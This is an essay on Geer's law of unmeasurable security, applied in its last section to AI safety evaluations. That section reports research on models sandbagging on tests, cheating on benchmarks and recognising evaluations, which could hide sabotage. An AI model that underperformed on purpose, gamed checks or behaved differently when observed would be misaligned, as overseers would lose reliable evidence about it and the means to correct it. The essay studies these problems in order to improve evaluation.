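# Geer's law on security that cannot be measured, and what it means for AI safety claims

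## The maxim, its author and its uncertain source

Geer's law is the computer security maxim that any security technology whose effectiveness cannot be empirically determined is indistinguishable from blind luck. It is usually attributed to Dan Geer, an American security analyst who trained as a biostatistician. Organisations often buy a protection, see nothing bad happen, and want to know whether the protection contributed to that. AI developers face much the same question when they report that a model passed its safety tests or that a filter prevents misuse.

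### What the words mean

A security technology is anything people adopt to keep an opponent from doing harm, such as a firewall, a virus scanner or a door lock. Its effectiveness is how much it lowers the chance or severity of harm, compared with not having it. This comparison is hard to make because a firm that runs a firewall for a year cannot observe the same year without one.

Determining effectiveness empirically means settling it by observation, without relying on the elegance of the design or the word of the vendor. This is sometimes possible. *Measuring Security*, a tutorial by Geer from about 2006, gives the example of the Witty worm, a self-spreading program that struck in 2004 after about 48 hours of warning. The University of California at Berkeley told its system administrators about the patch and left the rest to them. Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory scanned its computers and kept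 every unpatched one off the network. The university had 800 infections and the laboratory had one. The laboratory was a quarter of the university's size, so at the university's rate it would have had about 200. The attack rate (how often someone seriously tries to defeat the protection) is usually unknown. Here it was probably similar at both sites because they faced the same worm in the same days, though a comparison of two sites is not a controlled trial.

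Geer also describes a test he devised for a product meant to stop "zero-day" attacks, which exploit flaws nobody has yet fixed. He could not get samples of future attacks, so he installed the product on an unpatched 2002 copy of Windows XP and ran four years' worth of later worms and viruses against it. Geer thought the test worked well, and it is ingenious. But the people who wrote those viruses were presumably not trying to get past this particular product, and somebody will try once a product is popular.

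Many protections never get even that much of a test. In *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Cormac Herley notes that observation can show a system to be insecure but can never show an arbitrary system to be secure. It follows, he argues, that claims about what is *necessary* for security are unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could show them to be false. If an expert insists that staff must change their passwords every month, and a firm ignores the advice and suffers no break-in, the expert can always answer that the break-in has not happened yet. A claim that some measure is *sufficient*, however, can be refuted by one successful attack. Geer's law covers these claims too, since a refutation that is possible in principle is of little use to a buyer if nobody has ever mounted the attack.

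"Blind luck" then means that the good outcome would have happened anyway. Geer's tutorial reproduces a grid from a US government risk guide that illustrates this. Against an opponent with both the capability and the motivation to attack, the likelihood of the threat is medium if the controls work and high if they do not. Against an opponent without them, it is low in both cases. An organisation that nobody attacks therefore ends the year with a clean record, meaning a period in which nobody observed a failure of the protected system, whether its controls are good or useless.

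The word "indistinguishable" is about evidence. Under Geer's law, the owner of a protection that nobody can measure cannot know whether it works, even though it may work very well.

### Why an opponent makes measurement harder

Engineers routinely measure the reliability of ordinary products. In Geer's example, they slam a car door until the hinge sags and find that this takes 7,500 slams on average. The test works because engineers know in advance how a door wears out, and because future owners will treat the door roughly as the test rig did. Burglars and hackers, however, choose when and how to attack, and they look for weaknesses the testers missed. A long period without attacks may only mean that they are busy elsewhere.

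Bellovin (2006), in *On the Brittleness of Software and the Infeasibility of Security Metrics*, points out that bridges have load limits and safes have ratings for how long they resist attack. He asks what the corresponding figure for a computer system would be and, as his title makes clear, has little hope of finding one. Geer is more optimistic. He proposes measuring the effort a skilled attacker needs to break in, which he considers the most important number of all, and comparing it with the effort likely opponents would make. For example, he says that a taxi company should not try to defend itself against a national laboratory.

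The proposal has two weaknesses, both of which appear in the tutorial. First, this kind of stress testing measures how much force it takes to cause a known type of failure, but it doesn't find new types. Second, "secure" always means secure against a particular opponent, a point Geer takes from the writer Ian Grigg. Opponents keep changing, so a system that was secure last year may not be secure now, even if nobody has touched it, and measurements of its effectiveness go out of date.

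### Geer and the missing source

Geer has a doctorate in biostatistics from Harvard. Biostatisticians judge whether a drug works by comparing patients who took it with similar patients who did not, since those who took it might have been well anyway. Geer's law comes close to applying the same standard to firewalls. He has spent much of his career looking for usable measures of security. OWASP's *Dan Geer* (2012), a speaker's biography from a software security foundation, lists co-founding SecurityMetrics.Org among his milestones. He was for many years chief information security officer of In-Q-Tel, a not-for-profit venture firm that invests in technology for the US intelligence community, and according to The Cipher Brief's *An exclusive chat with cyber legend Dan Geer* he is now a senior fellow there.

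The sentence sounds like Geer, but it is unclear whether he wrote it. An older copy of the Wikipedia article on him lists it under "Attributions" without a reference, and the current article omits it. It does not appear in the version from about 2006 of *Measuring Security*, his very long set of annotated slides on this subject, where one would most expect to find it. His July 2010 messages to a cryptography mailing list express a similar idea in different words. Another security researcher, Peter Gutmann, also comes close to it in *Engineering Security*, a book draft. Gutmann (2013) observes that many security technologies are "secure" only because nobody has bothered to attack them, and one of his headings describes the certificates behind the browser padlock as "Indistinguishable from Placebo".

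People could easily credit Geer with a good line on this subject that someone else wrote. During those same days in July 2010, Tiemann (2010), a member of the mailing list, recommended *Security Metrics* as "Dan's book", and Geer had to explain that Andrew Jaquith wrote it and that he himself had contributed only the introduction. This doesn't count against Geer's authorship of the maxim, which he may well have said in a talk where a listener wrote it down. But the wording is attributed to him without a traced source, and anyone who quotes it should say so.

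### What Geer demonstrably wrote

The loss is small, because Geer made closely related points in dated texts. In November 2002, when he was chief technology officer of the security consultancy @stake, he sent the White House a response to its draft strategy for protecting computer networks. It was published the following April as *Comments on the National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* in *;login:*, the magazine of the computing association USENIX. In it, Geer (2003) wrote that "provable security is never affordable while affordable security is never provable". He does not argue for this observation. If it is right, buyers who lack measurements cannot rely on proof instead. Without quantitative measures, he warns, a market failure is unavoidable. Software vendors make security claims that their customers cannot check, and he wants such vendors either to accept liability for those claims or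 to submit them to an outside audit. He also observes that when protection succeeds, its costs become more visible over time, while its benefits become less visible as people forget the last disaster.

Geer returned to the subject in April 2007, in testimony to a US House of Representatives subcommittee on emerging threats and cybersecurity. *Dr Geer goes to Washington* (iang, 2007) reproduces his five-point summary. The first point is that the country needs a system of security metrics and that building one is a research problem. Another is that Congress "must never mistake the absence of evidence for the evidence of absence". If a legislator hears of no intrusions, the network may be safe, or nobody may have noticed the intruders. This adds a difficulty that the maxim leaves out. In the maxim's simplest case, the clean record is accurate and only its cause is in doubt, but here the record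 itself may be wrong. Geer also told the subcommittee that the share of charlatans among security practitioners was rising. He blamed a shortage of experts, though customers who cannot measure results will also have trouble telling experts from charlatans. He did not see report cards as an answer. In a further passage, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Second of the Three Wise Men* (2007), he warns against a world that is "procedurally correct but factually stupid".

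The remark closest to the maxim dates from 28 July 2010. Members of the cryptography mailing list had been arguing about public key infrastructure, the system of certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. The day before, the argument had turned to measurement. Palmer (2010), in *A mighty fortress is our PKI*, quotes Perry Metzger's complaint that a supposedly objective measure of security was not science because no experiment could falsify it. When another member called false metrics rampant in the industry and proposed making fun of them, Geer (2010) replied in the same thread with an invitation to a workshop on metrics. That remark followed in *A slight modification of my comments on PKI*, where Geer (2010) wrote that the design goal for any security system is a number of failures that is small but above zero. With zero failures "there is no way to disambiguate good luck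 from spending too much", since calibration needs outcomes that differ.

Geer's alternatives here are not quite those of the maxim. The maxim sets luck against a protection that works. In 2010 he sets luck against a protection that works and costs more than it should. The economics behind this are in his tutorial, where the total cost of security is the sum of what an organisation spends on prevention and what it loses through failures. The tutorial also repeats a rule of thumb from the cryptographer Adi Shamir, that halving a system's vulnerability takes twice the expenditure. The two fit together in a line of algebra. If expected losses are proportional to vulnerability, then spending *C* on prevention leaves expected losses of *k*/*C*, for some constant *k*, and the total cost is

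*C* + *k*/*C*.

This is lowest when *C* = √*k*, and at that point the expected losses are also √*k*. The cheapest policy, on these assumptions, leaves an organisation losing as much to failures as it spends on preventing them. An organisation that goes for many years without any failure has therefore either spent well beyond the optimum or been fortunate, and the zero alone does not tell it which. (How strong that inference is depends on how many failures one would otherwise expect, which is a question for statistics.)

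Geer then complained that regulatory compliance demands zero failures, so nobody can calibrate it or make it cost-effective. The blogger who had summarised the testimony reposted the remark the next day in *The difference between 0 breaches and 0+delta breaches* (iang, 2010). A reader objected in the discussion that formal product evaluations do not demand this at any level of assurance. The blogger conceded the point about regulators but held that the public and the press do expect perfection, and wondered whether people could learn to tolerate a percentage of breaches as they do with credit card fraud.

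Geer's advice suits cases like card fraud, where the losses are many, small and easy to count. But he wrote "any security system", which is surely too broad. In a passage of his own tutorial on keeping systems running, he grants that the right policy for a space mission is to suppress failures altogether, while Google can simply throw out a faulty machine. If one failure would be catastrophic, nobody can aim for a few to learn whether the defences work.

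### Measurement for the sake of decisions

According to the tutorial, Geer is interested only in metrics that support decisions about risk, and for many decisions it is enough to know which of two options is better, or in which direction an estimate is likely to be wrong. He does not ask for a precise figure for effectiveness. Hardly anything that security departments buy comes with one, so a strict reading of his law could condemn almost all of it. Geer (2016), in *For Good Measure*, a later column for *;login:*, repeats that decision support is the only reason to pursue security metrics, and adds that the trajectory matters more than the exact position. He was writing about an index of cybersecurity that he had run for five years with a colleague, Mukul Pareek, and he did not present it as an attempt at science.

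The tutorial traces some of this to an encounter with the head of information security at a large Wall Street bank. He wanted to know how secure the bank was, whether it was better off than a year earlier, whether it was spending the right amount, how it compared with its peers and how it could transfer risk. He had come from management audit, and he asked whether security people were too stupid to tell him. Geer thought the questions were sound and his field was poorly placed to answer them.

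What he offers instead is modest. Scan a system for flaws and compute some index of risk, *r*ₐ. Apply a patch, scan again, and call the new index *r*ᵦ. If the patch cost *c* to roll out, then each unit of risk reduction cost

*c* / (*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ),

and the organisation can rank its options by this figure and start with the cheapest. The index need not be accurate, so long as whoever computes it does so in the same way each time. It does have to track the harm that the organisation cares about. A scanner counts flaws that somebody already knows of, and a falling count is evidence of effectiveness only to the extent that attackers use those flaws.

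## Why a clean record does not show that a protection works

The argument behind Geer's law fits in a small model. Let *a* be the attack rate, taken here as the chance that someone makes a serious attack in a given year. Let *e* be the protection's effectiveness, taken here as the share of serious attacks that it stops. The yearly chance of a breach is then

*a*(1 − *e*).

Suppose one firm has a 5% yearly chance of attack and a protection that stops 90% of attacks. Its chance of a breach is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5% a year. Another firm has a 0.5% yearly chance of attack and a protection that stops nothing, so its chance of a breach is also 0.5% a year. Each firm has about a 95% chance of getting through ten years without a breach. If both do, nobody can tell from their clean records alone which firm's protection works.

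A manager who knows the attack rate can learn a little more from a clean record. With *a* fixed at 5%, the probability of ten clean years is 0.995¹⁰, about 0.95, if the protection stops 90% of attacks, and 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60, if it stops none. A manager who initially thought these two cases equally likely should now put the chance that the protection works at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. Reaching 95% would take about 64 clean years.

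These figures depend heavily on the attack rate. At 0.5% a year, ten clean years raise even odds that the protection works to only 51%. At 50% a year, they raise them above 99%, because a useless protection would almost certainly have failed by then. So a clean record can be good evidence that a protection works when it is under constant serious attack, but it is poor evidence about rare attacks, which are often the ones people most want to stop.

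The manager usually does not know *a* either. Suppose *a* is either 5% or 0.5%, the protection stops either 90% of attacks or none, and all four combinations are equally likely at the start. After ten clean years, the probability that the protection works has risen from 50% to 56%, and so has the probability that *a* is 0.5%. The clean record therefore supports the conclusion that attacks are rare as much as the conclusion that the protection works.

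All this assumes that the firm notices its breaches. In *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a keynote to the Black Hat security conference, Geer (2014) cites findings that unrelated outsiders discover 70–80% of data breaches. The victims might never have known if the outsiders had kept quiet. If a firm with a 5% attack rate would notice only a quarter of its breaches, ten apparently clean years raise the probability that its protection works from 50% to just 53%.

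### Counting attempts as well as failures

Failures are more informative than a clean record, but only alongside a count of attempts. A firm that reports four breaches may have stopped 36 of 40 serious attempts or none of four, and readers cannot tell which if the report lists only the breaches.

In *The Denominator* (2015), another of his columns for the USENIX magazine, Geer discusses a paper in which Eric Jardine makes a similar complaint about cybercrime statistics. Security firms usually publish raw counts of attacks or yearly changes in them. Jardine divides such counts by the growing size of the internet and concludes that cyberspace is much safer than people think. Geer agrees that counts are misleading without a measure of how much opportunity there was for trouble. But dividing by the size of the internet gives a breach rate per user or per site, which is still *a*(1 − *e*). This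 rate can show that being online has become safer, but showing whether the protections are responsible requires dividing by the number of attempts.

Attempts are hard to count, and a careless count makes the protection look better than it is. A login page that blocks a million automated password guesses has stopped nearly 100% of "attacks", but its owner has learned very little about what a skilled intruder could do. Geer worries that the number of things that could go wrong is unknowable in a system as interconnected as the internet, so any estimate of the denominator may be badly wrong. He adds that losses in such a system follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which rare events cause most of the damage and past averages are a poor guide. He asserts this more than he demonstrates it, though it would explain how years of small losses could precede an enormous one.

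Geer's example is the Nimda virus, which spread by five methods at once and in September 2001 was installing back doors on computers everywhere. An older virus called E911, which made modems dial the US emergency number over and over, was still available online. Anyone could have sent E911 through Nimda's back doors and, Geer believes, knocked out emergency lines across the country overnight, but nobody thought of it. He concludes that a day without a catastrophic attack does not make the next attack less likely, only more surprising. That is slightly too strong, since in the model above quiet years do lower a reasonable estimate of the attack rate. But the near miss is also evidence, and a count of catastrophes alone leaves it out.

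When testers control the attempts themselves, statistics gives a simple bound. Suppose that each trial has the same chance *p* of failure and that *n* independent trials produce no failures. The probability of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

*p* = 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, which drug researchers use when a trial shows no case of some side effect. After 300 failure-free trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The approximation is good for more than about 30 trials. For ten clean years the exact bound is 26% a year, and bounding the yearly chance of a breach at 0.5% would take about 600.

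The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero. Its reliability also depends on how well people searched for failures. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, anyone who reads that "no serious adverse effects were seen" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

The rule is further limited in security because it covers only attacks like those the testers tried. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug safety staff, notes that the rule also works for subgroups of patients, and the same arithmetic applies to kinds of attack. If 30 of the 300 trials used a new technique, the bound for that technique is 10%. If none did, there is no bound for it, and attackers look for techniques that haven't been tested.

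### Why protections accumulate

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) gives a short proof that no observation can refute a claim that a security measure is necessary. A critic would have to produce a system that lacks the measure and will never suffer a bad outcome, and nobody can observe that a system will never suffer one. Herley reports using a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not refute the advice to choose a stronger one.

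People often make the milder claim that a measure *improves* security. That sounds easy to test by comparing users who adopt the measure with users who don't. But if the two groups fare equally well, a defender of the measure still has several answers:

- It may be a backup, like a ship's lifeboats, which make no difference to the passengers unless the ship sinks.
- Attackers may be using a cheaper route for now.
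- The attack may be too rare for the comparison to detect any effect.

The last answer is often correct. Imagine an attack that hits one user in a million each year, and a measure that stops it completely. If two groups of a million users were followed for three years, the group without the measure would have three victims on average, and the group with it would have none. If the measure did nothing and there were three victims in total, all three would still be in the group without the measure one time in eight, by chance.

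Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and no difference appears, the claim that the measure works is false. He warns against conditions like "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", which are so vague that nobody can show they were met.

Without such commitments, he argues, protections only accumulate, because each new attack is a reason to add a measure and no observation is a reason to remove one. In his example, a user with 100 accounts follows the advice to have a different password for each. If the passwords are moderately strong, the user has to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. A unique password is *sufficient* to stop a breach at one site from spreading to another, but experts who treat it as *necessary* for all 100 accounts are demanding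 something impossible.

The security writer Bruce Schneier recommended the paper in his blog post *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, but called its thesis "both true and not true". He agreed that it is easier to make everyone take off their shoes at the airport than to argue that they can keep them on. But he pointed out that people can still compare measures by cost and effect, even if this is often "more of an art than a science". Herley agreed in the comments and said the field should make many more such comparisons. He complained that people let an appeal to some sufficiently motivated attacker outweigh the lack of any visible improvement.

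Schneier is right that the position is not hopeless, but comparing cost and effect requires some estimate of the effect. Researchers can also weaken the case for a measure by testing an assumption behind it. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, cite an experiment on the old rule that staff must change their passwords regularly. It found that many of the new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones. This removes much of the reason for believing that regular changes are necessary, though nothing could refute that claim outright.

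### The case of website certificates

Website certificates show how long a widely used protection can go without such a test. When a browser opens a secure connection, the site presents a certificate that a recognised authority should have signed. If the browser cannot verify the certificate, it warns the user, because someone may be intercepting the connection and posing as the site. Netscape introduced the system in 1995. According to Gutmann, the first rigorous study of whether certificates worked in practice came in mid-2005.

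The study he describes is from *Hardening Web Browsers Against Man-in-the-Middle and Eavesdropping Attacks* (Xia and Brustoloni, 2005). The researchers asked 17 male final-year computer science students to check a balance of reward points on a university website, spend some at an online shop and read the confirmation in a webmail account. The browser could not verify the certificates of the university site or the shop, and the shop's certificate was bogus. The webmail site had no encryption. They told the students to treat the points as real money and said they could refuse to visit any site that seemed too risky.

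All 17 students accepted the university's certificate and 16 accepted the shop's. A typical remark was "I always just click yes when I see these pop-ups." But six refused to use the unencrypted webmail. Gutmann concludes that certificates were worse than a placebo, since an invalid one reassured people who would otherwise have been careful. The evidence for that is thin, because the sites differed in purpose as well as in encryption, and only a handful of students behaved differently.

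The main result is more convincing, partly because of a follow-up test in which the same students repeated the tasks with a modified browser that explained the danger and offered no way past a certificate error. None of them reached the university site or the shop insecurely, and 16 of the 17 obtained the certificate they needed for the university site. After about a month of training on certificates and attacks, 12 of the students went back to the ordinary browser. Six still accepted the university's unverified certificate, and five accepted the shop's. The cryptography was the same throughout, so the weak point was the choice the browser gave the user.

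A bank in New Zealand accidentally ran a field test in the same month as the paper. Gutmann (2005), in *Invalid banking cert spooks only one user in 300*, passed on a news report that up to 300 BankDirect customers had seen a certificate warning and all but one had carried on. Two weeks later, Gutmann (2005), in *Citibank discloses private information to improve security*, cautioned that the figure might not be exact, since the one customer who stopped might have clicked the wrong button. The warning was also a false alarm. The customers who ignored it were connected to their real bank and came to no harm, which gave them another reason to ignore the next warning.

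Later measurements were less bleak. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data that browsers sent back to their makers to study about 25 million security warnings of several kinds during ordinary browsing. Users clicked through 70.2% of the certificate warnings in Google Chrome but only 33.0% of those in Mozilla Firefox. Laboratory studies had probably exaggerated the problem. In one, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. The gap between the browsers is harder to interpret, because getting past the warning took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox. Firefox also remembered a user's exceptions by default, while Chrome showed the same warning at every visit, and the study counted each one.

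However, the design of a warning clearly mattered. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reported that a redesigned Chrome warning had raised the share of warnings that users heeded from 37% to 62%. The new version made the safe option a bright blue button and hid the unsafe one, but users still did not understand the warning well.

Even these figures do not fully measure effectiveness. If people respond to a real attack as they do to a false alarm, the share who turn back is a ceiling on the share of interceptions the warning can stop, but it does not show how many interceptions occur. Herley and van Oorschot knew of no trial showing that people who heed certificate warnings suffer less harm than people who click through. Felt and colleagues do mention some real attacks, one on Facebook users in Syria, allegedly by the country's telecommunications ministry, and others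 on users of Google and GitHub in China. A few alert users may be enough to expose such an attack on everybody else, and a click-through rate does not measure that benefit.

### Can a proof or a known mechanism replace outcome data?

Under Geer's law, people must determine effectiveness empirically. One might object that this is unnecessary when they understand a protection well enough. Nobody needs a trial to know that a locked steel door will stop a passer-by. Geer seems to have some sympathy with this view. In his Black Hat talk, he said that he can generally tell what something is good for once he knows how it works, and that he isn't interested in a technology's advantages until then.

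In the model, this kind of knowledge raises the starting odds. If a manager understands the mechanism well enough to be 90% sure that the protection works, ten clean years at a 5% attack rate raise that only to about 93%. Nearly all of the confidence comes from understanding the mechanism, which is reasonable provided that the manager has the mechanism right.

Even a mathematical proof that a system resists every attack of a certain kind applies only where its assumptions hold. Its value, as Herley and van Oorschot write, is that it "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". They describe a version of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, that researchers had proved secure. Attackers could still recover small pieces of encrypted text by watching how real systems reported errors. The proof was valid, but its model left out differences in error reporting.

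So proofs reduce the measuring needed but don't eliminate it, because someone still has to check whether the real system matches the assumptions. Herley adds that some assumptions are easier to check than others. If designers wrongly assume that an attacker *cannot* solve a certain problem, a successful attack will reveal the mistake. But if they assume that an attacker *can* do something, such as steal a file of passwords, and no attacker ever does, nothing will reveal the mistake and they will keep paying for a defence against it.

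The certificate system had sound cryptography and a mechanism that experts understood very well. But it also depended on users turning back when the browser warned them, and a study of only 17 students was enough to put that in serious doubt. The objection therefore succeeds against Geer's law if only records of harm count as evidence, but it is much weaker if any observation bearing on whether the protection works counts, including tests of its parts.

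### Unknown effect and no effect

A protection may also work even if nobody has measured it. Herley found no good evidence for the usual advice that passwords should be long, complex, unique and frequently changed, but he added that the advice might still have value and that people get no feedback on whether it does.

It takes data to show that a protection has no effect. Since the late 1970s, experts had recommended digits and special characters in passwords on the assumption that users would then choose something close to random. Herley and van Oorschot report that when researchers eventually examined real passwords, they found that users did not, which is evidence against the rule. For advice like checking emails for suspicious links, the two found no trials of whether people who follow it fare better, so its effect is unknown. In the model, *e* is close to zero for a protection with no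 effect, but if the effect is unknown, *e* could be anywhere from zero to nearly one, or even negative if people take more risks because they feel protected.

The difference matters when someone is deciding whether to pay for a protection. Suppose a breach would cost a firm $1 million, the attack rate is 5% a year, and a protection is equally likely to stop 90% of attacks or none. Its expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.45 × $1 million, or $22,500 a year. The firm should buy it at $5,000 a year, even though nobody has shown that it works. At $30,000 a year, the firm should decline. But if the protection does work, it is worth $45,000 a year, and declining would lose the firm a gain of $15,000 a year. There is an even chance of that, so a test that settled the question would be worth up to $7,500 a year.

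## What a passed safety test says about an AI model

When a developer announces that an AI model has passed its safety tests, it means that testers looked for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, or a dangerous tendency, such as sabotaging its developer's work, and did not find one. Testing is better than waiting for something to go wrong, because testers can control and count the attempts. But finding nothing is reassuring only if the testers would probably have found the danger had it been there.

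### A safety test as a detector

Geer's 2014 column *Testing* applies doctors' standard terms for this problem to computer security. A test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A negative result from a very sensitive test lets a doctor rule out the disease, though the doctor's confidence should also depend on how common the disease is.

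Geer imagines screening a million items, of which 1% are bad, with a test that has a sensitivity of 99.99% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The test wrongly flags 99,000 good items but misses only one of the 10,000 bad ones, so the screeners can ignore the 891,001 items it clears and use a more expensive test on the rest. The scheme depends on the 99.99% sensitivity, which Geer assumes. Because only 1% of the items are bad, a test that never flagged anything would also be right 99% of the time.

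Now suppose that evaluators initially see a 10% chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and that their safety evaluation has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If its sensitivity is *s*, the chance that a model which passes is dangerous is

0.1(1 − *s*) / [0.1(1 − *s*) + 0.9 × 0.95].

| Sensitivity | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
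| 5% | 10% | 10% |

With a sensitivity of 5%, the test flags dangerous models no more often than harmless ones, so neither a pass nor a fail changes the chance that a model is dangerous. If dangerous models always passed, a pass would raise that chance slightly, from 10% to 10.5%.

Evaluators who don't know a test's sensitivity have to average over the possibilities. If they think 90% and 5% are equally likely, a model that passes has a 5.8% chance of being dangerous. Passing a second test with the same blind spots lowers that only to 5.3%, because if the first test misses most dangerous models, so does the second. If the two tests were unrelated, each with the average sensitivity of 47.5%, passing both would lower it to 3.3%. A long list of passed tests can therefore be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

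Geer's law applies here to the test itself. A developer who releases a model because it passed is relying on the test as a protection, and if nobody knows the test's sensitivity, nobody can tell whether it contributed to a good outcome. AI safety authors do not appear to cite the law by name, so this application is an inference from it. But the concern about sensitivity has come up in practice. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was with the "sensitivity of the alignment assessment", meaning Anthropic's tests for bad tendencies, which had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR suspected that there was more.

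### Why sensitivity is hard to learn

To measure a safety test's sensitivity directly, evaluators need models that some other method has shown to be dangerous, just as doctors can check a screening test against biopsies. AI evaluators have few such confirmed cases, and they have several reasons to expect the test to miss dangerous models.

A test can show that a model is able to write a working attack, but a failed attempt does not show that it is unable to, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but never an upper bound. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of the examples of a common type of memory flaw. Other researchers then gave the same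 model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts, so the first result had not shown that the model was harmless.

How much this matters depends on who might do the harm. Barnett and Thiergart say that for misuse by people, evaluators need only be better than the likely attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, and they can have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training. Evaluators lose much of that advantage if someone steals the model. If the worry is that the model itself will act against its developers, evaluators have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and nobody has a method for telling how close they are.

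Later evidence supports the lower bound but suggests that it can be raised. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that researchers had trained to sandbag, meaning to deliberately underperform on tests. Training these models on a single correct answer to a test question restored their full performance. It sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models too, so the original tests had also understated those models' abilities. The method requires someone who can supply a correct answer, however, and Barnett and Thiergart had already objected that this kind of training cannot draw out abilities that no human has, since there are no examples to train on.

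The tasks in a test are also stand-ins for the real danger. Evaluators can't ask a model to attack a power station, so they set it puzzles that resemble parts of such an attack. Failing the puzzles shows that a model is safe only if a real attack requires the ability to solve them. Scores can also overstate a model's ability, so a test sets a reliable lower bound on that ability only if the scoring is sound. NIST, the US standards agency, found models cheating on coding and hacking benchmarks by looking up answers online, or by crashing a server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it. Kang reports in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* that an agent that did nothing outscored OpenAI's o3-mini on one benchmark.

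Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for sabotage by having them work as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. The institute found that making the software environment more realistic removed most of the clues it gave. When asked, however, models could still tell the alignment tests from real use by the tasks themselves.

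It is also hard to know when a model has recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the institute found Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An evaluator who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

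Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges in its review of earlier studies. In one study, thoughts about being tested made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. In another, such reasoning made models act covertly less often. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites an experiment in which directly altering models' internal representations of being tested changed how readily they complied with harmful requests. But when Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, made audits of coding models much harder to tell from real use, raising their realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%, they found no significant change in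 how often the models cheated. Perhaps the models would have cheated whether or not they recognised the test, or perhaps the improved audits were still too easy to recognise. Unrealistic tests may not have hidden much cheating on code, but sabotage could well be different, since a model that wanted to sabotage its developer would have a stronger reason to wait until it was not being tested.

### Declaring the assumptions

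If developers can't measure sensitivity, they can at least say what they are assuming about it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require this. For an existing model, a developer who treats a pass as evidence of safety is assuming that

- the evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm,
- a model that fails the stand-in tasks could not do the dangerous ones, and
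- the evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities.

Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, for instance that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous ability does. Under the proposal, developers would publish and justify each of their assumptions, and outside experts would review them. If the justifications were inadequate, development would have to stop, even if no test had found anything wrong.

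That last condition puts the burden of proof on the developer, and most of the disagreement will be about that. Barnett and Thiergart think that many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, especially for models acting on their own, so a strict regulator who adopted their rule would presumably halt much of AI development at once. If the regulator accepted weak justifications, the rule would make the developer's document longer without adding much safety.

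Still, the disclosure part is useful by itself. Anthropic's sabotage report comes fairly close to it. According to METR's review of a later version (METR, 2026), the report covers eight routes by which sabotage could lead to harm and makes four general claims that weigh against all of them. One is that models trained under Anthropic's current practices are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own. Another relies on the alignment assessment whose sensitivity METR had questioned. Outsiders could direct their criticism at that claim because Anthropic had written it down.

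### Certifying the process instead

Some security experts would rather judge an AI developer by how it works than by its model's scores. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a research group co-founded by the software security expert Gary McGraw, makes this case in *No Security Meter for AI* (2026). The paper calls AI benchmarks "fundamentally broken" because models can train on the answers once a benchmark is published, and because benchmarks tend to measure narrow performance. It also cites research from the University of California at Berkeley, which found that people could exploit eight of the most prominent benchmarks for AI agents to get near-perfect scores without completing a single task.

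The Berkeley finding seriously undermines the use of those benchmarks to compare abilities, but it bears less directly on safety. A model that cheats its way to a high score on a hacking test looks more dangerous than it is. Cheating gives false reassurance on tests where a high score is meant to indicate safety, such as benchmarks of secure or honest behaviour. BIML's other point, that a model good at security tasks is not necessarily secure, applies more directly.

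BIML compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on one famous kind of bug and on hiring people to attack finished products. Over the next decades, practitioners moved on to inspecting source code and design, and then to standards that describe what well-run firms do. BIML expects something similar to work for AI. In the meantime it recommends good assurance processes, though it acknowledges that even these will not measure how secure a system is.

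An auditor can check process measures, such as whether a developer reviews its training data or limits access to its models. Geer's law concerns whether these practices reduce harm, which is a separate question. For example, a firm can prove that all its staff change their passwords every month without showing that this prevents break-ins. BIML's historical argument shows that the software industry came to rely on process standards. This is some evidence that experienced people found these standards useful, but it doesn't measure their effect.

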